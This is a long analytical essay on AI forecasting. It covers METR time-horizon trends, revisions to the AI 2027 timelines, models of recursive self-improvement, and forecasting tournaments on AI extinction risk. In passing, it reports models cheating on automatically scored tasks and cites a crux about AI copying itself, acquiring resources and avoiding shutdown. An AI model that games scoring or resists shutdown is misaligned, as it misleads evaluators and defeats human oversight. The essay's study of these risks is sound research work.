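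That can't explain the growth since early 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed the easy stretch with a horizon of one hour. Less than a year later, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, which is a doubling about every 100 days. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but this rate is much closer to a doubling every 89 days than every seven months.

The fast rate may still be temporary. AI companies have recently put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Its share of their total computing power started small, so they could increase it quickly for a while, but it can't go above 100%. This is a good reason not to extend the 89-day rate for five years, though a weaker reason to expect a slowdown in any particular month. Todd writes that his own forecasts from early 2025 underestimated progress because he often chose a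 rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress stayed on the new one.

### What the extrapolation leaves out

METR has very few long tasks, and it has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 in its January set. The other times are estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models succeed at almost everything in it. If a model rarely fails, METR can't tell where its success rate would fall to 50%. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable on its page of latest results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the measured part of the line ends at about a tenth of a work-month.

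Some forecasters fill the gap by converting other test scores into horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam describes a rule of thumb that each five-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, goes with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Todd has used a similar index from Anthropic to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate may be right, but it assumes that the old relationship between the index and the horizon still holds, so it isn't evidence that METR's trend line has continued.

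A 50% success rate is also too low for most work. Few employers would keep someone who failed at half of their month-long projects, especially if another person needed days to find out which ones had failed. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours. Reaching a work-month from there takes 5.4 doublings rather than 3.8, which at four months per doubling would happen around the beginning of 2028. Employers often need success rates of 95% or 99%, and Kwa and colleagues had too little data to measure horizons at those rates with confidence.

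Cheating can also distort the results. A computer scores every task in METR's original set, so a model may pass without doing the work, much as the boat-racing agent did. The horizon comes out too long if METR counts those runs as successes, but may come out too short if it counts them as failures, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. With so few long tasks, a handful of such runs can noticeably change the result.

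A bigger problem is that the tasks have clear instructions and a definite end, whereas much of a real job is working out what needs doing. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for "messiness", which included whether a task was new or its surroundings kept changing, and found that among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people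 at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results fit the way companies train AI. Reinforcement learning suits work that a computer can quickly check, such as coding. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take a year to learn whether the choice was good. Almost all of METR's original tasks suited this training, so its trend line probably reflects the kind of work AI does best.

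Even a horizon of a full work-month would therefore fall well short of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which takes in far more than software.

### How AI 2027 got its dates, and how they have moved

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Todd points out that the story follows the course of events the group thought most likely, which is different from a median forecast. Someone who thinks 2027 is the most likely single year can still have a later median if they put most of the probability on the years after it.

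To get a date from METR's line, the group needs to decide how long a horizon an automated coder would need. It defines an automated coder as an AI that an AI company would lay off all its human software engineers to keep using for writing software. Kokotajlo first thought this would take an 80% horizon of three years. In April 2026 he cut that to one year, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and he also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

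A rough calculation shows how much these choices affect the forecast date. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is nine doublings from Mythos Preview's four hours. If each doubling takes four months, the horizon would reach a year in spring 2029. Requiring a three-year horizon instead would add about six months, and a doubling time of 5.5 months would add more than a year. Kokotajlo's date is earlier than spring 2029, probably because his model allows the doublings to get faster.

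The group admits that this method is weak. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, says that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It adds that people strongly disagree about whether the doublings will speed up, and that the answer can change the forecast date enormously. The group now prefers to look at uplift, which is how much faster AI makes the engineers at AI companies.

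| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| around January 2026 | automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | all the authors: likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the author |

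The milestones in the table get harder to reach. An automated coder only has to replace software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually every task, and could automate all white-collar work. The table gives no dates for superintelligence, which is harder to reach than any of these milestones.

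The November forecasts come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. They rely little on time horizons and most on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's help alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

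They then tried several ways of forecasting a superhuman AI researcher. Extending the trend in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Extending the uplift that staff reported gave mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027. These methods draw on much of the same evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. If that evidence is misleading, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

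Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of what it found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much", and Cotra herself called for much more concrete evidence.

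Some people who worry a great deal about AI also think the group's forecasts are too early. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the default. He also thinks much of the November revision should have come sooner, because AI companies had been describing faster progress for months. The group's dates have shifted by more than a year in under twelve months, so planning around any one of them would be unwise.

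### How accurate AI 2027 has been so far

Todd reports that events have moved at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, by the forecasters' own grading. If that pace held for the whole period from April 2025, what the story describes for the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029.

The time horizon in the story was somewhat ahead of reality. One of the curves behind it put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. When METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes that August, a commenter on tdo's thread called this strong evidence against the curve and doubted that any model would catch up that year. No model reached four hours in 2025, but Mythos Preview did a few months later.

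The story's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. Lifland and colleagues also believe that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic is five months ahead of the story. This is a good record for a scenario that many people regarded as extreme. But the events that would matter most, such as AI taking over research entirely, are still to come in the story, and its record on revenue is weak evidence about them.

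### Do the tests match real work?

Naam thinks METR's line and the forecasts that rely on it are badly misleading about real work. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often AI succeeds at tasks inside their own companies. Naam uses these figures to calculate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI number upward from the company's own to account for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from test scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

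Part of that gap arises because METR times skilled people who have never seen the code before, and people who work on it every day are much faster. When METR compared the two groups on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. AI did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. Naam accepts that a tenfold difference was to be expected, which leaves a factor of three or four to explain.

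A constant gap would only delay the forecasts. Even a factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would add about 20 months at the four-month rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon on real work rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continues, adding a fixed delay won't correct the forecasts, and it could be many years before AI can complete a work-month task.

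Four months is a short time to judge a trend, though, and OpenAI's staff may be giving AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. Kwa and colleagues found that AI was improving about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones, which suggests that the gap between the two is steady. But the newest models they tested date from early 2025, and a computer could score even their messy tasks.

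Short horizons on real work are also compatible with the faster progress METR found at Anthropic. An AI that reliably finishes hundreds of 15-minute jobs can save a research team a lot of time, even if people still have to choose the jobs. An automated coder has to work without people doing that, so long, messy tasks matter much more for the forecasts than for today's speed-up. OpenAI's monthly figures are the best public evidence on how quickly AI is improving at these long tasks. Anthropic, whose progress led to the November forecasts, has not released equally detailed data.

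## Whether AI would quickly pass the human level

The scenario in *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up its own development. This idea is about sixty years old, but until very recently nobody had machines good enough to test it.

### Good's argument and the head start in speed

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, each generation of machines could design a better one, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

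Mandel adds that a machine wouldn't need to start out cleverer than people. Computers run much faster than brains, so a machine that matched the best person on any intelligence test would already be ahead on speed. It could probably also copy itself and change its own code. Mandel thinks these abilities would set off the loop that Good described, and AI would soon pass the human level. Forecasters on the website Metaculus also expected this to happen quickly. In July 2023, their median estimate of the time between a weak form of AGI and superintelligence was about 8 months, down from 14 months the previous November.

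Speed helps most when thinking is the slow part of the work. An AI that plans an experiment in a second may still have to wait a week for the result. Good's "unquestionably" is also too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that there may be no intelligence explosion if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the machines run short of something they need, such as computing power.

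*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a self-improvement loop that a whole research operation could run, using AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres. The loop doesn't require a single program that rewrites itself, but each round of improvement has to make the operation better at producing the next. A company can hand more and more work to AI without this happening, so AI's share of the work is only indirect evidence that an intelligence explosion is coming.

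### A model of the loop

Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and his colleagues developed the model behind much of the current work on this question. It compares how much more research better AI can do with how much harder each further improvement becomes.

The model tracks software efficiency, which is how much AI work developers can get from a fixed amount of computing power. If it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many equally able AI researchers. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles once. Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. After each doubling of software efficiency:

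1. The next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did.
2. The AI researchers get through twice as much research per month.

The first divided by the second is 2^(1/r − 1), so each doubling takes that many times as long as the one before. The doublings speed up if r is above 1, keep a steady pace if r is exactly 1, and slow down if r is below 1.

The table shows how long ten doublings would take, which is about a thousandfold improvement, if the first one takes a time T.

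| r | Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | Time needed, relative to the previous doubling | Ten doublings | If T is 3.6 months | If T is 7.6 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9 | 1.44 times | 0.72 times | about 3T | 1 year | 2 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | about 6T | 2 years | 4 years |
| 1.0 | 2 times | the same | 10T | 3 years | 6 years |
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | about 25T | 7 years | 16 years |

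The two values of T come from estimates of current progress that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Software efficiency doubles every 7.6 months if it triples each year, and every 3.6 months if it grows tenfold each year.

Full automation could make the first doubling much shorter than that. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that a single leading company has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. A thousand times as many wouldn't make progress a thousand times as fast, since many would duplicate each other's work. But if they cut T to one month, ten doublings would take about two years even at r = 0.8. With r below 1, progress eventually slows,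 but AI could go far past the human level first.

When r is above 1, the model also predicts an impossible result, an infinite number of doublings in a finite time (about 9T at r = 1.2). Real software would reach some limit first, but the model doesn't include one. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case, in which ability becomes infinite. Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress happening in months or less, which is the only one of the two that could happen.

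### Estimates of r

Published estimates of r are too close to 1 for anyone to be confident whether the true value is above or below it. Chan and colleagues rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

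The two ends of that range require software to have very different amounts of room for improvement. In the simple model above, progress becomes ten times as fast once software efficiency has improved about 130-fold if r is 1.9, or a millionfold if r is 1.2. Software may well have room for a 130-fold improvement, but a millionfold improvement is much harder to count on.

Ho and Whitfill are themselves cautious about such numbers. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they say experts disagree mainly for lack of strong evidence, since the studies so far have used flawed data and models.

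Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both roughly triple each year, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, exactly on the dividing line. Other estimates in their paper would put r on either side of that line. It would be 2.1 if software efficiency grew tenfold a year, and 0.83 if it grew 2.5-fold, which is one estimate for the main stage of training the largest models.

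Research effort is just as hard to measure, because AI companies don't publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, and progress hasn't sped up to match, r is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. All these estimates also describe research done mostly by people, and AIs doing research might run out of good ideas earlier or later than people would.

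### Whether rising costs refute the idea

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), El Louadi, a management researcher in Tunis, treats rising research costs as evidence against an intelligence explosion. El Louadi reports that annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

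The test scores don't support much of a conclusion, because MMLU scores can't exceed 100% and the gains had to shrink as models approached the top. The rising amount of research needed for each doubling doesn't settle the question either, because an explosion requires only that the supply of research grow faster than the difficulty. Even at r = 1.9, each doubling takes 44% more research than the last.

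El Louadi's better argument is the record of self-improving systems. As of November 2025, no AI had kept improving itself without human direction. In experiments that attempted this, systems improved slightly for one or two cycles and then levelled off. People had thought of every major advance in how AI systems are built.

The sixty years without an intelligence explosion since Good's article are weaker evidence than El Louadi suggests. For nearly all of that time no machine could do useful AI research, and Good never claimed that machines without that ability would improve themselves. Only the last year or two provide a real test, and the result is not yet known. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) says that self-improving AI agents have shown promise in coding and other areas, but that it remains unclear how well they can make research on the most advanced models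 more efficient.

### Chips, data and waiting time

Automated AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and only 10% for final training runs, according to one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If the company suddenly had a million automated researchers but no additional chips, most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested.

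How much this matters depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If a small test can show whether an idea will work in a huge model, the same chips can run more and more tests as software gets more efficient. If the test has to be huge too, the limited data available suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible, according to Chan and colleagues.

The evidence is mixed. Researchers can predict some results of large training runs from very small ones. But the study behind the 2.5-fold figure above found that software efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year in small models, which suggests that some improvements help mainly at large scale, so small tests could miss them. Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu tried to measure how much extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but their results were inconclusive.

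An AI company could find out more directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress, as Cunningham and colleagues propose. They admit this would be expensive. A cheaper version would be to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, and how much more with twice the chips.

Some delays don't depend on the number of chips. A large training run can take three months or more, and if every new generation of AI needed one, there could be only about four generations a year, however capable the AI designing them. Developers can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training. More efficient training also lets them reach a given level of ability sooner. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

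Training data could run short as well. The supply of text on the internet will probably grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers already get around this with reinforcement learning. Much of AI research suits that method too, because an AI agent can change a piece of training code and measure whether it now runs faster.

### The tasks AI can't do yet

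The simple model assumes that AI does all the research. If people still have to do some of it, they can hold up everything else. The October 2026 paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two kinds of progress that the model combines. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it produces on those tasks from a given amount of computing power. Gains in efficiency alone eventually stop helping much, because the tasks AI can't do limit the overall pace.

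Cunningham and colleagues describe the same effect within the software itself. Suppose that training a model has two equally costly stages, and AI makes one 100 times cheaper but can't improve the other. The total cost falls from 100 units to 50.5, and further progress on the first stage can't bring it below 50. From outside, this would look like an explosion that began and then stopped. They call this a "growth spurt" and consider spurts likely, because AI helps much more with some parts of training than with others. It helps most with tasks whose results a computer can quickly check, such as making a program run faster, and should help less with the basic design of a model.

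The reply to the objection about bottlenecks is that AI keeps taking on new tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that an intelligence explosion could happen despite bottlenecks if automation spread fast enough through research on both software and chips. Their result comes from a mathematical model, and nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow the rest. Making better chips also requires factories that take years to build, so the feedback loop would run far more slowly for chips than for software.

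### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic has used an R&D Automation Index to track how much of its research is done by AI. The share of work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the models' errors could affect the result.

If the 26% figure is a share of working time, and AI did that part instantly while people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. On the same assumptions, AI would have to do 90% of the work for research to go ten times as fast. The total speed-up can be larger because AI also helps people with the work they still lead. In September, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration. A month later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, but the estimate is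 too recent to show whether that pace will last.

In September, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose the priorities. The company made the measurements itself. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

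Other measures of the speed-up vary widely. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gave a self-reported gain of about four times. The company also said that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This last figure measures lines of code, and a researcher who gets eight times as much code may spend the time saved checking it or running experiments that weren't worth running before.

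AI systems also have gaps in ability that would be odd in a junior researcher. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have beaten human experts on a problem in AI safety research, and that an automated system produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Yet GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can finish in hours or days. A company can give such a system a great deal of work and still need human researchers for the tasks it fails.

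### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to measure the loop. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and chips stopped growing. In their model, it would if

r × (gain in research productivity per unit of AI ability) × (gain in AI ability per unit of software efficiency) > 1

They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set r at 1 and the third term at about 6.5, so the second term has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate, from what engineers say about how much AI helps them, that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents launched.

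If software efficiency triples in a year, the index rises by about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research productivity too. At 9% per point, they multiply it by only about 1.9, so the loop helps but would fade by itself.

That conclusion depends largely on setting r at exactly 1. With Ho and Whitfill's lowest central estimate of 1.2, the threshold falls to about 13%, still above 9%. With their highest, 1.9, it falls to about 8%, and AI progress would already be self-sustaining. If r is 0.83, the threshold rises to nearly 19%. The 9% figure is no more certain, because it comes from engineers' own reports. Cunningham and colleagues also think it has been rising lately, and they published before METR's October estimate for Anthropic.

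The paper by Chan and colleagues has unusually prominent authors, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It concludes that productivity gains from AI have "not yet reached the threshold" for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. On this point it cites an earlier version of the work by Cunningham and colleagues, so it shouldn't count as a second measurement. The two teams also overlap with the rest of the field. Davidson is an author of one paper, and Whitfill, who helped make the best-known estimates of r, is an author of the other.

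The author list shows that senior people at two leading companies are willing to say publicly that their own work may set off an intelligence explosion. Like other company researchers, they have inside knowledge and a commercial interest in the subject, though warning that humanity could lose control would be an unlikely way to attract investment.

### Superhuman at some things first

An explosion in AI research would not necessarily lead straight to superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between "narrow" abilities, which help to improve AI software, and "broad" ones, which matter for the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI to keep improving its own software. AI could therefore become superhuman at programming and parts of mathematics while remaining mediocre at running a hospital.

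AI research happens mostly on computers, which is one reason to expect AI to automate it early. In biology, by contrast, researchers have to grow cells and test drugs on patients, and more thinking can't shorten a five-year trial to a month. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI that surpassed people in every field might not greatly speed up technological progress, because people would still have to run experiments, build supply chains for unusual materials and follow regulations.

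This objection is strong against predictions that superintelligent AI would transform the physical world within weeks, but weaker against the claim that AI would quickly pass the human level in thinking. A system could choose much better experiments than any human biologist, even if each experiment took as long as before. Skills in programming and mathematics could also carry over to fields where results are harder to check. In November, METR found that models were still weak on tasks that required judgement, which suggests that this hadn't happened much by then.

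Slow progress in the physical world would also not necessarily make people safer, because it can hold back defences more than threats. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into one person at a time. In cybersecurity, attack and defence both happen on computers, so AI could speed them up equally. It could also speed up alignment research, if people can check the work of an AI that is better at the research than they are.

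## Forecasting panels scored against events

Nobody can yet check a forecast of when AI will pass the human level. But some forecasters have answered both short-term questions about AI and questions about human extinction, and many of the short-term answers can now be scored.

The largest exercise of this kind was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran it from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons.

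### The 2022 tournament

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that participants went through four stages, refining their forecasts and written reasons in teams. The organisers gave prizes for good written reasons, so participants gained by persuading each other as well as by being right.

Because accuracy on a question about 2100 is hard to reward, the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored higher the closer they came. This gives people a reason to think carefully now, but it rewards them for knowing other people's opinions, which may be wrong.

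The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. These were the median answers:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction from AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
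| Catastrophe from AI, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |

The AI experts rated extinction from AI by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, compared with 88 superforecasters, so recruiting a few different experts could have noticeably changed their median.

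The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. A nuclear war could kill billions of people and still leave survivors in remote places. Some teams argued similarly that AI would have little reason to devote the extensive resources needed to kill the millions who live in such places.

These figures cannot be compared directly with the 10% median from the AI Impacts survey, which also includes permanent disempowerment. In the tournament, a future in which AI ruled over eight billion living people would have counted as neither extinction nor catastrophe.

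The superforecasters gave AI a high priority despite their low probabilities. When participants divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. But when they divided $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second after the tournament. Hadshar suggests that they thought work on AI risk was short of money at the time, so extra funding would do more good there than elsewhere.

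In both groups, the people who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower estimates of risk, but their skill at this is a weak reason to trust the lower numbers. The top fifth of AI experts by this measure, only five people, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who belonged to a fairly small community and had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

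The answer format may matter even more. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noticed that in the institute's survey of the public, people gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be smaller in the tournament, since most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still be far larger than the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters.

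### Why months of argument changed few minds

Participants argued for four months with money at stake, yet neither side changed the other's views much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if they had looked mainly for evidence that confirmed their views. People may do this when their forecasts won't be proved wrong any time soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated others' long-range estimates of AI risk.

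The first of these findings also has an innocent explanation. Someone who expects ordinary progress until 2030 and disaster in the 2060s will give unremarkable short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones. The second is harder to explain away, because participants had spent months reading each other's views.

In comments on the announcement, some participants said that written threads were a poor way to discuss such a complicated subject, and one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by the time it came. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Others suspected that many participants, perhaps including some of the AI experts, had never properly encountered the arguments for extinction risk.

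In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether better conditions would help. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI risk. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents show that they understand each other's position and then agree on what evidence would change their minds. It included moderators, one-to-one video calls and seminars with AI experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

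Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate explained little of even this small shift. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

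The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. A person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is:

P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe, given yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe, given no)

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a crux that was fairly informative by the project's standards. Someone whose estimate is 25% might see a 20% chance of a reassuring result, which would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance of no such result, which would raise it to 29.7%. Even so, the more likely outcome would change the estimate by less than five percentage points.

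One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Theoretical arguments seldom moved the sceptics, but they said a real demonstration like this would worry them. The concerned group would be somewhat relieved if years of further progress passed without one. On average, though, the team expected that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only slightly, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

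The two groups largely agreed that human-level AI would come. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans now have over other species. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

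The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand-year period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a set of terrible outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being, while the concerned group gave 40%. Several sceptics objected to being thought complacent, and one said that "a 1% risk is a high risk".

The sceptics started their forecasts from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that when humans arrived on a continent, many of its large mammals often died out. They also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* thought the concerned group's position required such arguments, because anyone predicting a break with history needs a theory to explain it, whereas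 a sceptic can point to the record. Another replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument which fails to persuade people chosen for their accuracy probably isn't good enough.

The reply carries less weight because most of the evidence for the superforecasters' skill comes from political forecasts less than two years ahead, rather than from questions like this one. The team also chose sceptics who already put the risk below 1% and looked for concerned participants likely to put it above 10%, so both groups contained people whom the usual arguments had not persuaded.

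### The short-range questions, three years later

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with what happened on the 38 of 172 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. The clearest miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The experts had expected AI to win its first gold medal in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

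The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on four AI questions. MATH consists of competition math problems, MMLU tests knowledge, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
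| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad result alone doesn't prove that the superforecasters judged badly, because outcomes with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence that they did. On each question, the experts had given the actual result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. If the questions were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But much the same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

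Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate, partly because both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The experts expected faster change in both fields, so their forecasts were closer on AI but further off on carbon capture. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

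Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the questions favored the rules, because many concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Even so, the result gives some support to extrapolating AI trends a few years ahead rather than relying on intuition about how fast progress should be.

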